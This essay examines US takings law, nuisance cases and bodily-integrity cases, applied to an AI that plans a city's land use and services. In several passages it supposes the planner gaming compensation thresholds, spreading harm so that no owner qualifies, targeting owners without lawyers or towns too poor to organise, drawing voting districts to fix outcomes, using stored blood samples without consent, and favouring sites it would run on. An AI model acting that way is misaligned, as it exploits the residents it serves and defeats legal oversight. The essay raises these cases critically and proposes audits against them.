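Justice Kennedy, writing for a five-to-three majority, treated the two lots as one property and found no taking. He told courts to consider the land's physical features, its treatment under state and local law, and the restricted part's effect on the value of the rest. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented. He would normally use the lot boundaries set by state law, because otherwise the government could influence the size of the loss by choosing what to compare it with.

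That worry is serious when an AI manages a city's land register. It could recommend merging adjoining lots one year, for administrative reasons, and restrict half of each merged lot the next. Owners can manipulate boundaries too. Someone who expected the ban could transfer the low-lying part of her garden to a company she owned, then claim that the company had lost everything. Using the boundaries as they stood before anyone proposed the plan would prevent both.

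Temporary bans raise a similar difficulty. Planners around Lake Tahoe banned most building for 32 months while they worked out how to keep the lake clear, and the owners said they had lost all use of their land for that period. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court ruled against them, six to three. Justice Stevens reasoned that if courts could divide ownership into periods of time, every permit delay would count as a total loss for the period it lasted. He said judges should use the *Penn Central* test instead, but suggested they should be especially sceptical of a ban lasting more than a year.

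At an interest rate of 5%, losing all use of a piece of land for 32 months costs about 12% of its value. A one-year ban costs less than 5%, but if the city renews it indefinitely, it costs almost all of the land's value. The Court's doctrines on duration are hard to reconcile. SCOTUSblog's *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. Michigan* describes a petition that contrasts *Cedar Point* with *Tahoe-Sierra*. In *Cedar Point*, asserting control over a property right was enough for a taking, while in *Tahoe-Sierra*, duration mattered. The gym also asked the justices to clarify or overrule *Penn Central*.

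### Conditions on a permit

A government that can refuse a permit can often get what it wants by attaching a condition. The Nollans wanted to build a larger house on their beachfront lot in California. The state's coastal commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their land along the beach. The commission's reason was that a bigger house would block the view of the sea from the road, but a path along the beach would not improve that view. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus", or real connection, to the problem that would justify refusing the permit.

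*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a city can demand from an owner who wants to build. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her hardware store in Oregon and pave its car park. The city asked her to hand over land in the floodplain for drainage and a public greenway, and a further strip for a cycle path. More paving causes more runoff and a bigger shop brings more traffic, so the demands were related to her project. But the city hadn't shown why flood control required public access to her land, or how much traffic the path would offset. The Court required "rough proportionality" between the demand and the effects of her project.

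Local governments often use a fee schedule instead of negotiating with each owner. El Dorado County, California, charged George Sheetz $23,420 for road improvements before he could put a small prefabricated house on his land. The fee depended on the type and location of the development, and the county didn't estimate the traffic from his house. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the limits on permit conditions apply to legislatures as well as to individual officials. Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a planning commission that refuses a building permit unless the owner hosts its annual holiday party in her backyard. An owner who badly wants to build will agree, so courts can't treat her agreement as proof that the demand was reasonable.

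The Court left open whether a fee schedule for a whole class of properties must be as precise as a demand on one owner. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought the same standard should apply, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed that the Court had never forbidden reasonable formulas. In July 2025 a California court upheld the fee and, according to the law firm BBK (2025), held that the county needn't justify it parcel by parcel. Hodges (2026), writing for the firm that represented Sheetz, reports in *Sheetz after Sheetz* that California's supreme court then removed the opinion's value as precedent and that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. The county later agreed to refund about $9.5 million in traffic fees in a separate lawsuit over whether it had made findings that state law required.

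One argument for setting traffic fees by a schedule is that studying each house separately is expensive. An AI could estimate the traffic from one small house for almost nothing, so a city that used AI would have less excuse for charging the homeowner for part of the traffic from a shopping centre.

The conditions test also suits an AI that controls services people need. A city system might offer a household flood insurance only if it shared the location data from everyone's phone. Following Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion in *Sheetz*, a court would ask whether the city could have ordered the household to hand over the data without paying for it. If not, the condition must be connected to the household's own flood risk and be no larger than that risk warrants. One weakness of the test is that a planner could ban an activity completely and then sell exemptions, and the broader the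 ban, the more exemptions it could sell. Courts would therefore have to examine the ban itself as well as the conditions for an exemption.

### Oregon pays for nearly everything

A simpler approach would compensate owners for any restriction that lowers the value of their property. Oregon tried something close to this in 2004, when 61% of voters approved Measure 37. The measure covered land-use rules adopted after the owner's family acquired the property. If such a rule reduced the property's value, the government had to pay the owner the difference or exempt them from the rule. There were exceptions for nuisances, health and safety, and federal requirements.

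By March 2007, owners had filed 7,562 claims covering about 751,000 acres. Payments could have totaled billions of dollars, and the claims filed in Portland by December 2006 came to more than $250 million. One fruit farmer in Hood River County asked for $57 million or permission to build 800 houses on 210 acres. Governments couldn't afford to pay the claims, so they almost always granted exemptions. The first government to offer cash instead was the city of Prineville, which valued a couple's loss at $47,000. The couple wanted $200,000.

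Neighbours then discovered that the old rules had protected them too, as people who had bought homes or vineyards in quiet areas faced new subdivisions and gravel pits next door. In November 2007, 62% of voters approved Measure 49, which ended commercial and industrial claims. Under the measure, most owners with claims against existing rules could build only one to three homes, or up to ten on less valuable farmland if appraisals proved a large enough loss.

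Claims under Measure 37 probably also overstated what the rules had cost owners. A protected valley might have 100 lots, each worth $150,000. If the government exempted one owner, her lot might be worth $500,000, because a buyer could build a house with a view nobody else could spoil. If it exempted everyone, each lot might be worth $200,000. If all 100 owners claimed one at a time, they would ask for $35 million in total, although the rule had cost them only $5 million.

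Oregon's experience counts against paying for every loss by this formula, but it is weaker evidence against paying when a government has more money and a better formula. An AI could estimate each owner's loss by comparing the valley with and without the rule, including what she gains from the limits on her neighbours. The city would still need enough money to pay. Otherwise, people with the most valuable development plans would escape the rules, and everyone else would have to live with the effects of that development.

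### When each step is small

Most of the cases so far each concern a single large restriction. An AI that runs much of a city would be more likely to act through hundreds of small ones, such as a limit on paving, a curfew for deliveries, or a rule about what people may keep in a basement. If each rule removes 10% of a property's remaining value, ten of them remove 65% and eighteen remove 85%. A court that examined each rule separately would see only modest losses, none of which looked much like a taking.

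A default can have the same effect as an order. The city's system could enrol every household in a scheme that lets drainage robots cross its garden, and give people ten days to opt out. Many would miss the message. The city could then say they had consented, though it would have gained roughly the kind of access that *Cedar Point* treats as a taking.

People are also unlikely to sue over small losses. If each rule costs an owner $3,000 and a lawsuit costs $50,000, no sensible owner will challenge any of them, so it matters a great deal whether winners recover their legal costs. *SCOTUS sets a date for arguments in pipeline eminent domain case* (Soraghan, 2026) reports that the U.S. Supreme Court set argument for November 9, 2026 in a dispute between North Dakota landowners and a gas company over whether state or federal law governs such costs. Owners do sometimes win long disputes over accumulating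 rules. In June 2026 the Court declined to hear a case about increasingly restrictive zoning in the Florida Keys. *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case* (Bolado, 2026) reports that this left in place a ruling that a city had failed to pay the owners properly.

One remedy would be to keep a running account for each person, starting from a fixed date, of every loss the AI's rules have caused her. A software update or a new department shouldn't reset it. It should include losses that don't show up in land prices, since a tenant can lose the use of her home without owning anything that falls in value. It should also subtract the benefits she gets from similar limits on her neighbours, but not a share of every benefit to the city, because that would offset almost any burden.

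If her losses passed some threshold, perhaps 20%, a person outside the planning department could be required to review the whole account. The review needn't automatically lead to payment, because some of the rules might have stopped her from endangering other people, and Brandeis was surely right that the public shouldn't have to pay owners whenever it forbids something dangerous. One drawback is that the city would need to know a lot about its residents to keep the account accurate.

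### Fixed lines or judgment

Fixed rules are predictable and easy to apply, but an optimizer can work out exactly how far it can go under them. Under *Lucas*, destroying all of a lot's value requires payment, so a planner trying to save money might leave 6%. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001). An owner who had hoped to develop wetlands claimed a loss of $3.15 million, but he could still build a house on the dry part of his land, which was worth $200,000. The Court held that he hadn't suffered a total loss. It also warned that a state can't avoid paying by leaving an owner a token interest, but this safeguard works only if judges can tell what counts as token.

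Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky's Tel Aviv study suggests that human officials don't necessarily exploit such lines. An AI instructed to minimise spending might be much more likely to exploit them.

An optimizer could exploit case-by-case balancing even though the test has no fixed line to stay just short of. It could learn from thousands of past decisions which owners had weak expectations, little evidence or no lawyer, and place restrictions on similar owners. It could also write a persuasive account of the public benefit of every rule. An owner would have to rebut that account at her own expense, under a test so vague that a lawyer couldn't tell her whether she was likely to win.

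Fixed rules seem best for interference that is easy to recognise and that the planner can usually do without, such as entering a house or attaching equipment to it. Judgment is harder to avoid for ordinary limits on use, because a ban on storing explosives and a ban on building a home can cost an owner the same amount. An auditor could make both approaches harder to exploit by rerunning the planner with a different threshold for compensation. If its plans cost owners 84% of their property's value when payment begins at 85%, and 74% when payment begins at 75%, the planner is designing its restrictions to avoid paying. A court could then treat those restrictions as takings even though each falls below the threshold.

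## What is owed to people whose surroundings are made worse?

The residents of the 25 homes beside the pumps would get little help from any of these rules. They would hear noise from machinery on the city's land, but the city wouldn't enter their houses or restrict what they did there.

Air, water, noise and light constantly cross property lines. Requiring the neighbours' consent for every crossing would stop people from frying onions or running a bus, and an AI could do almost nothing in a city. But if neither consent nor payment were ever required, an AI could make a house unbearable without touching it. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who goes by davidad, has remarked that clean air and water may need separate rules, and courts have tried several.

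### Smoke and bombers

A man named Richards owned a brick house in Washington, D.C., about 114 feet from the mouth of a railway tunnel that Congress had authorised. About 30 trains passed each day. Cinders got into the rooms, vibration cracked the walls, and fans in the tunnel blew the engines' gases out of the end near his house. His tenant left, and the house's value fell from about $5,500 to $4,000.

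In *Richards v. Washington Terminal Co* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished two kinds of harm to a man who lived near a railway tunnel. Richards could recover nothing for the ordinary smoke, noise and vibration of passing trains, which everyone near a railway had to put up with. Justice Mahlon Pitney, citing an earlier New Jersey judge, wrote that if all of them could sue, the railways would come "to a standstill". But fans blew the gas from the whole tunnel out at one point, close to Richards's house, and the Court held that Congress could not impose "so direct and peculiar and substantial a burden" on him without compensation.

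Pitney also limited the railway's immunity to harm it couldn't reasonably avoid. If ventilation shafts would have prevented the damage at a reasonable cost, the company had no excuse for it; otherwise, the railway needed Richards's house, and the company could buy or condemn it. Pitney relied on an earlier case in which a railway's engine house had disturbed services at the Baptist church next door. That railway had permission to build engine houses, but not wherever it liked if another site would have spared the church.

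It is odd to require that a person be singled out, because each person's claim then gets weaker as more people suffer. Pitney conceded that the rule was hard on landowners. By his count, 15 states had already changed their constitutions to require payment for property "taken or damaged", so that people near a railway might recover something.

The Causby family had a chicken farm near an airport in Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942 the military started using the airport, and bombers coming in to land passed 83 feet above the farm. The planes kept the family awake, and about 150 chickens died after flying into walls in fright. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the government argued that the air was open to everyone. Justice Douglas mostly agreed. He wrote that the old doctrine that a landowner owns everything up to the heavens had "no place in the modern world", since it would make every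 transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. But he held that flights are a taking if they are "so low and so frequent" that they directly interfere with the use of the land.

A lower court had put the loss at $2,000, and the justices sent the case back for it to define what the government had taken. In *Causby v. United States* (1948), the lower court defined it as a right to fly between 83 and 365 feet above the farm. The government had given up that right by then, and the family received $1,435, including compensation for the chickens, plus interest.

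Douglas distinguished Richards's case because the planes flew directly over the Causbys' land. On that reasoning, a neighbour just outside the flight path might get nothing, even if the same bombers woke her. Justice Black, dissenting, thought the real complaint was about noise and glare, which are not considered a taking when they come from a road. He wanted to leave the matter to Congress because aviation was changing fast and a constitutional rule would be hard to revise. That is a reasonable worry about any developing technology, but his approach would have made the Causbys wait for a statute.

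### The price of a cement plant

Oscar Boomer and his neighbours lived or worked near a cement plant outside Albany that shook their properties and covered them in dust. New York courts had long ordered polluters to stop whenever the damage was substantial, and they counted $100 a year as substantial. They had once ordered a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to stop polluting, to protect a single farm downstream.

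In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), New York's highest court abandoned that rule. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the trial judge had put the permanent damage to the neighbours at $185,000, or about 0.4% of the investment. The court granted an injunction against the plant, to be lifted once the company paid for the permanent damage. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the court replaced a property rule with a liability rule. Under the old rule, each neighbour could have demanded far more than his loss in return for letting the plant stay open, much as a landowner can by holding out against an embankment.

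Judge Matthew Jasen objected that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong". He would have given the company 18 months to solve the problem and then shut the plant if it failed. He noted that the company had known about the neighbours when it started production in 1962, and argued that forcing people to accept pollution for a private company's profit was not a public use. *Judicially Licensed Pollution*, a law review note on the case, also calls the result condemnation for private use. The majority replied that no single company could invent better dust control on a deadline, and that the prospect of damages would encourage the industry to look for it.

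Jasen had the better argument about what happens after the payment. At 5% interest, $185,000 is equivalent to $9,250 a year. Suppose that five years later somebody invents a $100,000 filter that would stop the dust. A company that owed $9,250 every year would buy it, but one that had already paid for all future dust would save nothing by doing so. An AI that monitored the dust could recalculate the payment each year at little expense, and the company would still have a reason to reduce the dust. Annual payments would also be fairer if the first estimate was wrong, as it may have been here. When one of the unsettled claims went back to trial, in *Kinley v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1973), the judge found that the plant had reduced the property's value from $265,000 to $125,000. Including temporary damages, that owner alone received $175,000.

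The judgment also covered only the neighbours who sued. Jasen cited evidence that fine dust endangered the general public, but the majority left that problem to public agencies. A planner that counted only the harm it had to pay for would miss most of the harm.

### Who should change, and who should pay?

The court in Albany compared the harm from the dust with the harm from closing the plant. Ronald Coase had given the classic argument for doing so in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He pointed out that the problem is reciprocal, because protecting one side imposes a loss on the other, though people usually ask only how to restrain the person causing the harm. One of his examples was an English confectioner who had used noisy machinery for many years before the doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. An English court ordered the confectioner to stop using the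 machinery. The noise had not bothered anyone enough to sue until the doctor built his room, so both of them had caused the conflict.

Coase was right that stopping a harm has a cost, and a planner that ignored this would close every cement plant. But his point doesn't settle who should bear the cost. If lorries pass the home of a child with asthma, it may be cheaper for her family to move than for the lorries to take another road. An AI that minimized only the total cost would tell the family to move and might not pay for it. Even if it did pay, many people would say that the family had been wronged, because the lorries' owners had no right to make the air around the child dangerous. To avoid that result, the AI would need a prior rule about who is entitled to the air.

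### Claims that tenants have too

The American plaintiffs all owned property, and their compensation depended largely on its value. If ten of the 25 homes beside the pumps are rented, a payment based on property value will compensate the landlords for lost resale value, but the tenants, who will lose sleep, will get none of it.

The European Convention on Human Rights protects people's homes and their private and family lives, whether or not they own the building they live in. Gregoria López Ostra, the applicant in *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), lived with her family 12 metres from an unlicensed plant in Lorca that treated tannery waste. Its fumes made people ill. The town rehoused residents for a few months and partly closed the plant, but the smells continued. The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that severe pollution can violate the right to home and family life even if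 it does not seriously endanger health. It awarded her 4 million pesetas, then about $30,000.

Residents near Heathrow Airport did less well in *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003), which concerned a 1993 scheme for night flights. By 12 votes to 5, the court found that the government had struck a fair balance between their sleep and the economic value of the flights. It noted that the flights disturbed only about 2 or 3% of people in the area, and that house prices hadn't fallen, so anyone unhappy could move without losing money. That is little comfort to a disturbed resident who has lived there all her life. The residents did win on the narrower point that the English courts had no adequate way to examine whether the disturbance was justified.

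The court noted that the plant in Lorca was operating illegally, whereas the night flights followed British law and the government had studied their effects. The noise an AI planner causes would normally be lawful and thoroughly studied too. A right that mainly protects people against illegal or careless pollution would therefore do little for those affected by the noise, although it would at least give tenants a claim.

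### Twenty-five homes beside the pumps

Under the test from *Richards*, the neighbours of the pumps would have to show that their burden was peculiar to them. They could argue that 25 households were putting up with noise so that the whole city could stay dry. The city would answer that the noise affects everybody near a pump, just as train noise affects everybody beside a railway. The outcome depends on whether a court compares the 25 households with the rest of the city or with one another. The *Armstrong* principle supports the first comparison, because the rest of the city benefits from the pumps.

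A planner could also avoid the test by spreading the harm. Suppose the pumps would reduce the value of each of the 25 homes by $40,000, or $1 million altogether. With smaller pumps all over the city, 5,000 homes might lose $1,000 each. The total harm would be five times as large, but no household would stand out, so the city might owe nothing. A planner that tried to minimise the city's spending would choose the smaller pumps. To prevent this, the city would have to count the losses in full when it compared plans, whether or not the law made it pay for them.

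Pitney's requirement that the harm be unavoidable is harder to get around. Suppose the city has four options:

| Option | Extra cost to the city | Loss left to the 25 homes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pumps as planned | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Put thick glazing in the homes | $375,000 | $300,000 | $675,000 |
| Fit silencers to the pumps | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Move the pumps to an industrial site | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 |

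If the city owes nothing for noise and cares only about its budget, it will run the pumps as planned. If it must pay for any remaining loss, glazing is its cheapest option, and a welfare maximiser would choose glazing too. Silencers would cost $25,000 more than glazing in total but would let people sit in their gardens. Under the church case, the city might have to move the pumps because another site would work, although moving them costs $225,000 more than glazing. As with Taney's lot, someone has to decide how much extra is worth paying.

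What people are owed for noise should probably depend on how bad it is. Most people accept some noise from the neighbours, and a city that spent $225,000 to spare 25 households a faint hum would be wasting money it could spend on other residents. But if the pumps woke people every night, the same spending, $9,000 per household, seems a modest price for letting them sleep.

The city could also let each household choose its own remedy for any remaining noise. An owner might take a yearly payment or sell to the city at the price her house would have fetched without the pumps. A tenant might take a separate payment or get help with moving. Residents who exaggerated would receive more, so the AI would still need a way to check complaints. Microphones at the fence could measure the noise without any need to listen inside people's homes.

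### Can a town refuse?

Neighbours sometimes want to keep a project out altogether, whatever it would pay them. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. The side favouring limits won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. Nine of the measures were non-binding. The side favouring limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of developments such as data centres.

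Opponents of data centres worried about electricity bills, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). In a poll mentioned in the same article, only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their own community. Supporters pointed to jobs, investment and property tax revenue (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

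A collective refusal gives a town something like a property rule over its surroundings. Residents don't have to prove that the noise would be a nuisance or accept a court's estimate of their losses. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the votes to a long-standing demand by Black environmental activists for a say in whether polluting facilities get built near them. Compensation can't meet that demand, because it is offered on the assumption that the project will go ahead.

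The main objection is that each town counts its own costs and ignores the benefits to everyone else. People who would move into new apartments usually can't vote in the town that blocks them, and people who need electricity can't vote in every county that a power line must cross. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centres (Aton (2026), *Coming to a county near you*). After the November vote, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause until the end of June 2027 (Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). States can override local vetoes. According to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), this worked for housing but is unlikely to happen for data centres because they are so unpopular.

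A local veto does less damage when the project can go elsewhere. A data centre that would suit any of 20 towns needs only one to accept. A power line that must cross all 20 has the same problem as the embankment, which is why governments often force easements for them. If each town independently has a 10% chance of accepting the data centre, the chance that at least one accepts is 88%. That figure is too optimistic, because towns watch one another and 40 votes out of 41 went the same way. Still, an AI planner should have to look for a willing town before asking anyone to override an unwilling one.

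A town may end up accepting a project because it is poor or has nobody with the time to organise a campaign, rather than because it is a good site. Mahoney reports that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour. A town's consent can also harm its neighbours, since a data centre can draw on a river or power grid that several towns share. An AI that chose sites by looking for the least resistance would find poor or unorganised towns very efficiently, and it might have its own interest in the result if it was going to run on the computers.

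A refusal can also single somebody out. Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district, and approved the developer Prologis's plans for a 250-megawatt one. This November, about 80% of voters backed a ban on any above 25 megawatts. Giella (2026) reports in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* that Prologis sued nine days after the election, arguing that the ban can't lawfully apply to a project that already had permits and was substantially built. Calabresi and Melamed described a rule that could fit such a case, under which neighbours may stop a polluter if they compensate him. Trenton could keep its ban and pay Prologis for what it spent in reliance on the permits, though not for the profits it hoped to make. The voters would then have to decide whether keeping the data centre out was worth that much to them.

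Whether a vote protects the 25 households depends on who can vote. In a citywide referendum, they would lose to 200,000 households who wanted to stay dry. If only the 25 voted, they could keep the pumps off any site near them, however badly the city needed it. As a compromise, a district of 2,000 homes could vote, but an AI that could predict how each street would vote could draw the district to produce either result.

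## Is the body different from property?

The resident with the rare antibodies would lose a citywide vote too, and nobody else is in her position, so a district vote wouldn't help her either. The city might propose to treat her blood like the 40 houses, taking what it needs and paying a fair price. Most people would find that worse than forcing someone to sell a house, and American courts would probably agree. But courts have let the state draw a suspect's blood against his will and draft men to fight in wars, so the protection they give the body isn't absolute.

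### What courts have allowed

Robert McFall had a rare bone marrow disease and would probably die without a transplant. His cousin, David Shimp, was the only known suitable donor, but he refused. A donor's marrow normally grows back, but according to Quimbee's case brief, *McFall v. Shimp*, Shimp worried about the anaesthetic, lasting pain, and whether chemicals at work had damaged his ability to regrow it. In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), a judge of the Pennsylvania Court of Common Pleas declined to order the donation. He called Shimp's refusal "morally indefensible", but the common law doesn't require people to rescue one another, and he thought that taking tissue by force would create a rule that "would know no limits". He left open whether McFall could sue for damages.

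In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), the person resisting was a suspect. A Virginia shopkeeper had exchanged shots with an armed robber, and about 20 minutes later police found Rudolph Lee eight blocks away with a gunshot wound in his chest. The state wanted surgeons to remove the bullet as evidence. A judge approved the operation after hearing that the bullet lay just beneath the skin. X-rays then showed that it was about an inch deep in muscle, and the surgeon now wanted to use a general anaesthetic.

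The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to allow the operation. Justice Brennan weighed the medical risk and Lee's loss of control over his own body against the state's need for the bullet. That need was weak because the shopkeeper had already identified Lee. Brennan took this approach from *Schmerber v. California* (1966), in which the Court had allowed a forced blood test on a suspected drunk driver. A doctor had drawn the blood in a hospital, with almost no risk or pain, and drunkenness was hard to prove in other ways.

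During a smallpox outbreak in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1902, Jacobson refused a free vaccination. He said a childhood vaccination had made him seriously ill. A court fined him $5 and ordered him held until he paid. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine, seven to two, in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Justice John Marshall Harlan, grandfather of the Harlan who dissented in *Armstrong*, reasoned that a community may defend itself against an epidemic, but that judges could still protect someone whose health made vaccination dangerous. Nobody had tried to vaccinate Jacobson by force, and his lawyers told the Court that no state did so.

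Harlan also pointed out that the state could make a man join the army and risk being shot. The Court confirmed this in 1918, when it unanimously upheld a draft of men aged 21 to 30 for the First World War, in a decision that Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint as *Selective Draft Law Cases*. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that just government includes a "reciprocal obligation of the citizen to render military service", and he dismissed in one sentence the objection that a draft is involuntary servitude. An article in Lawfare calls the opinion "rambling, barely-coherent". It does little to explain why the state may make a man risk his life in war but may not take a pint of his blood.

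| What somebody wanted | Was the person a danger or a suspect? | Would force reach inside the body? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McFall*: marrow for a dying cousin | No | Yes | No |
| *Schmerber*: blood from a suspected drunk driver | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| *Winston*: a bullet from a suspect's chest | Yes | Deeply | No |
| *Jacobson*: a $5 fine for refusing a vaccine | Possibly a danger | No | Yes |
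| *Selective Draft Law Cases*: men for the army | No | No, though many might die | Yes |

### A resource or a threat

Jacobson might have caught smallpox and passed it on, whereas Shimp endangered nobody. Jacobson's neighbours would have been slightly safer if he had never existed, but McFall would have been just as ill if Shimp had never existed. The public wanted protection from Jacobson, while McFall wanted to use Shimp. Like McFall, the city wants to use someone, since the disease that floods spread would threaten it even if the resident with the antibodies had never lived there.

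The same test shows why a house is different. The embankment would work just as well if the 40 owners had never been born, because the city needs only their land. The antibodies it needs, however, are part of the resident. In *Is the Body Special?* (2009), Eyal quotes the philosopher Warren Quinn, who held that a person consists of his body and mind. Quinn thought people should therefore have the main say over what happens to their own body and mind, whether or not this produces the most welfare.

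The draft is the obvious problem for this explanation, because the army uses conscripts who haven't threatened anyone. A defender could say that a draft spreads a burden over a whole class of citizens under a statute, while McFall asked a judge to impose one on a single man, relying only on a statute from the reign of Edward I. But a legislature could also register everyone's tissue type and require whoever matched a patient to donate. *McFall*, a single county court's ruling on the common law, doesn't settle whether that would be lawful. Perhaps liberal societies simply make an exception for war, and the exception is harder to justify than White thought.

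### Depth, replacement and sale

Lee kept some protection even though he was a suspect, so the depth of an intrusion must matter too. Eyal describes a common view that each person has several boundaries, one inside another. Entering someone's flat needs a good reason, entering the bedroom needs a better one, and going beneath the skin needs a better one still. This view fits the different results for Lee's bullet and the drunk driver's blood. It also suggests that a great enough need might justify a small intrusion, which the judge in *McFall* denied.

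Physical danger is only part of this. Eyal puts the risk of dying from a properly performed kidney removal at 0.03%. In Lee's case, the state's expert at first estimated a 0.1% risk of death. Soldiers have often faced much worse odds. Brennan was also troubled that doctors would drug Lee unconscious and search inside him, which would have been objectionable even if the operation were perfectly safe.

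Another explanation, that money can replace a house but not a kidney, doesn't show why the body in general is special. It is a good reason to treat a kidney differently from blood, which the body replaces by itself. But the widow can't get back the house where she has lived for fifty years, while the resident would make up a lost pint of blood in weeks. If replaceability mattered most, the city should be more willing to take the blood than the house.

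Bans on sale don't explain the difference either. American law lets people give away a kidney but not sell one, so kidneys are partly under an inalienability rule. A kidney therefore has no lawful market price, which is the usual measure of just compensation. But Americans can lawfully sell their blood plasma to companies, and no state takes it from people who refuse to sell.

### Who owns cells after they leave the body?

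John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor at UCLA, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had secretly arranged to keep parts of it for research. For nearly seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle to give samples of blood, skin, marrow and sperm. Golde told him the samples were needed for his health and had no commercial value. Golde grew a line of cells from Moore's, and the university patented it. Companies agreed to pay Golde and the university at least $330,000 over three years, and later another $110,000.

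In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California took these allegations as true to decide whether Moore had a case. It held that Moore could sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests when asking for consent. But Moore could not sue for conversion, which means interference with somebody's property. The court doubted that he still owned the cells, since special statutes govern blood and organs, and it feared that researchers would stop sharing samples if any sample might lead to a lawsuit.

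The resident's blood therefore has its strongest protection while it is still inside her. Suppose a hospital took some last year for a routine test and kept what was left over. If nobody was planning research at the time, the duty to disclose would give her little protection, and she might not own the sample. The city's AI could find it in the hospital's records and make the treatment without speaking to her. The California court left open the possibility that a patient could forbid research on her cells, but the resident could object only if she knew about the sample.

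An AI that both gave residents medical advice and planned for the city would have the same conflict of interest as Golde. The court worried that a doctor with a research interest might order a test that was useful to science but of little benefit to the patient. The city's AI could do the same to every resident whose body contained something useful. At the least, it should disclose what the blood is for and who stands to profit, and someone with no stake in the treatment should give the medical advice.

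### Do the sick have a claim on the healthy?

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris challenged the idea that healthy people may keep their organs while others die. He imagines two patients, Y and Z, one who needs a heart and one who needs lungs. Killing one healthy person, A, would save them both. None of the three has done anything to deserve death. Y and Z propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever transplants could save two or more people and no organs were available, a central computer would choose a donor at random, and doctors would kill them.

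Suppose that in a population of a million, 1,000 people a year die for lack of an organ, and each donor can save two of them. The lottery would kill 500 people and save 1,000, cutting everyone's average yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. A system that counted only deaths would rate the lottery as an improvement. Harris thought people might get used to the fear, as they do to the danger of dying on the roads. He was less confident that anyone could keep the computer safe from unscrupulous programmers.

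Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, raised a utilitarian objection. Someone who can get a new heart from a healthier person has less reason to look after his own, so the community's health would decline and the lottery might end up losing more lives than it saved. Harris had proposed to exclude patients who caused their own illness, but Singer thought it impossible to identify them without regulating almost every part of people's lives. Singer may be right, but the lottery has a more serious problem. Most people would still object to the killing even if an AI identified these patients by monitoring everyone's meals.

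Harris (1978) quotes a better objection from J. G. Hanink, who argues that Y and Z can't have A killed without intending his death, while a doctor can fail to save them without intending theirs. Harris's original paper answers that Y and Z only want the organs, and would be delighted if A could live without them. But they do intend to cut A open and use his organs, whereas a doctor who leaves A alone isn't using Y and Z for anything. If the wrong lies in using someone's body without consent, Y and Z still commit it even if they hope A survives.

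Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a less deadly use of somebody's body in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). You wake up connected to a violinist, whose admirers have kidnapped you because only your kidneys can keep him alive. Thomson argued that his right to life doesn't give him a right to use your body, so you may disconnect yourself. If he needed you for only an hour and it did you no harm, refusing would be indecent, but it still wouldn't violate his rights. The judge in *McFall* took a similar view of Shimp. As Cécile Fabre notes in *Justice and the Compulsory Taking of Live Body Parts* (2003), Thomson made an exception for someone who maims people hoping they will die. If his victims then need organs to live, Thomson thought it wouldn't be unjust to take his, even though that would kill him.

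Thomson's view is most open to challenge in her one-hour case. If staying connected for an hour would save the violinist's life and barely burden you, it isn't obvious why he has no claim on that hour. Some countries punish people who fail to make an easy rescue, and most governments tax better-off people to help strangers in need.

Nozick thought that comparison counted against redistribution. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he criticised John Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off. He wrote that such a principle, if applied to individuals, might require the state to take an eye from someone who can see and give it to someone who can't. A follower of Rawls can reply that the principle covers the institutions that divide up what people produce together, which doesn't include their eyes. Finding the example repellent also isn't enough to show that redistribution is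 wrong. Thomson complained in *Some Ruminations on Rights* that Nozick never gave a theory of rights, or even a clear idea of why redistributive taxes violate them.

Fabre accepts part of what Nozick found absurd. She argues that if people in need have a right to the material resources they need for a decent life, the sick sometimes have a right to body parts for the same reason. In her view, nobody has to give so much that their own life is no longer decent. She thinks giving blood or marrow is rarely too great a sacrifice. She suspects even a very poor person should give a pint of blood to save someone's life, but hesitates to say the same about a kidney. In her book *Whose Body Is It Anyway?* (2006), she also defends organ sales. Gheaus, who reviewed it, describes a system in which the state may confiscate live organs to save lives, but people may sell organs once they have met the demands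 of justice.

Timothy Wilkinson responds that if Fabre's principles lead to confiscation, we might give up the principles. Eyal offers a fuller explanation, which Fabre describes in *Against Body Exceptionalism*. Eyal argues that people usually see a trespass into the body as utterly disrespectful, so forced extraction harms their chances of self-respect in a way that a tax bill normally doesn't.

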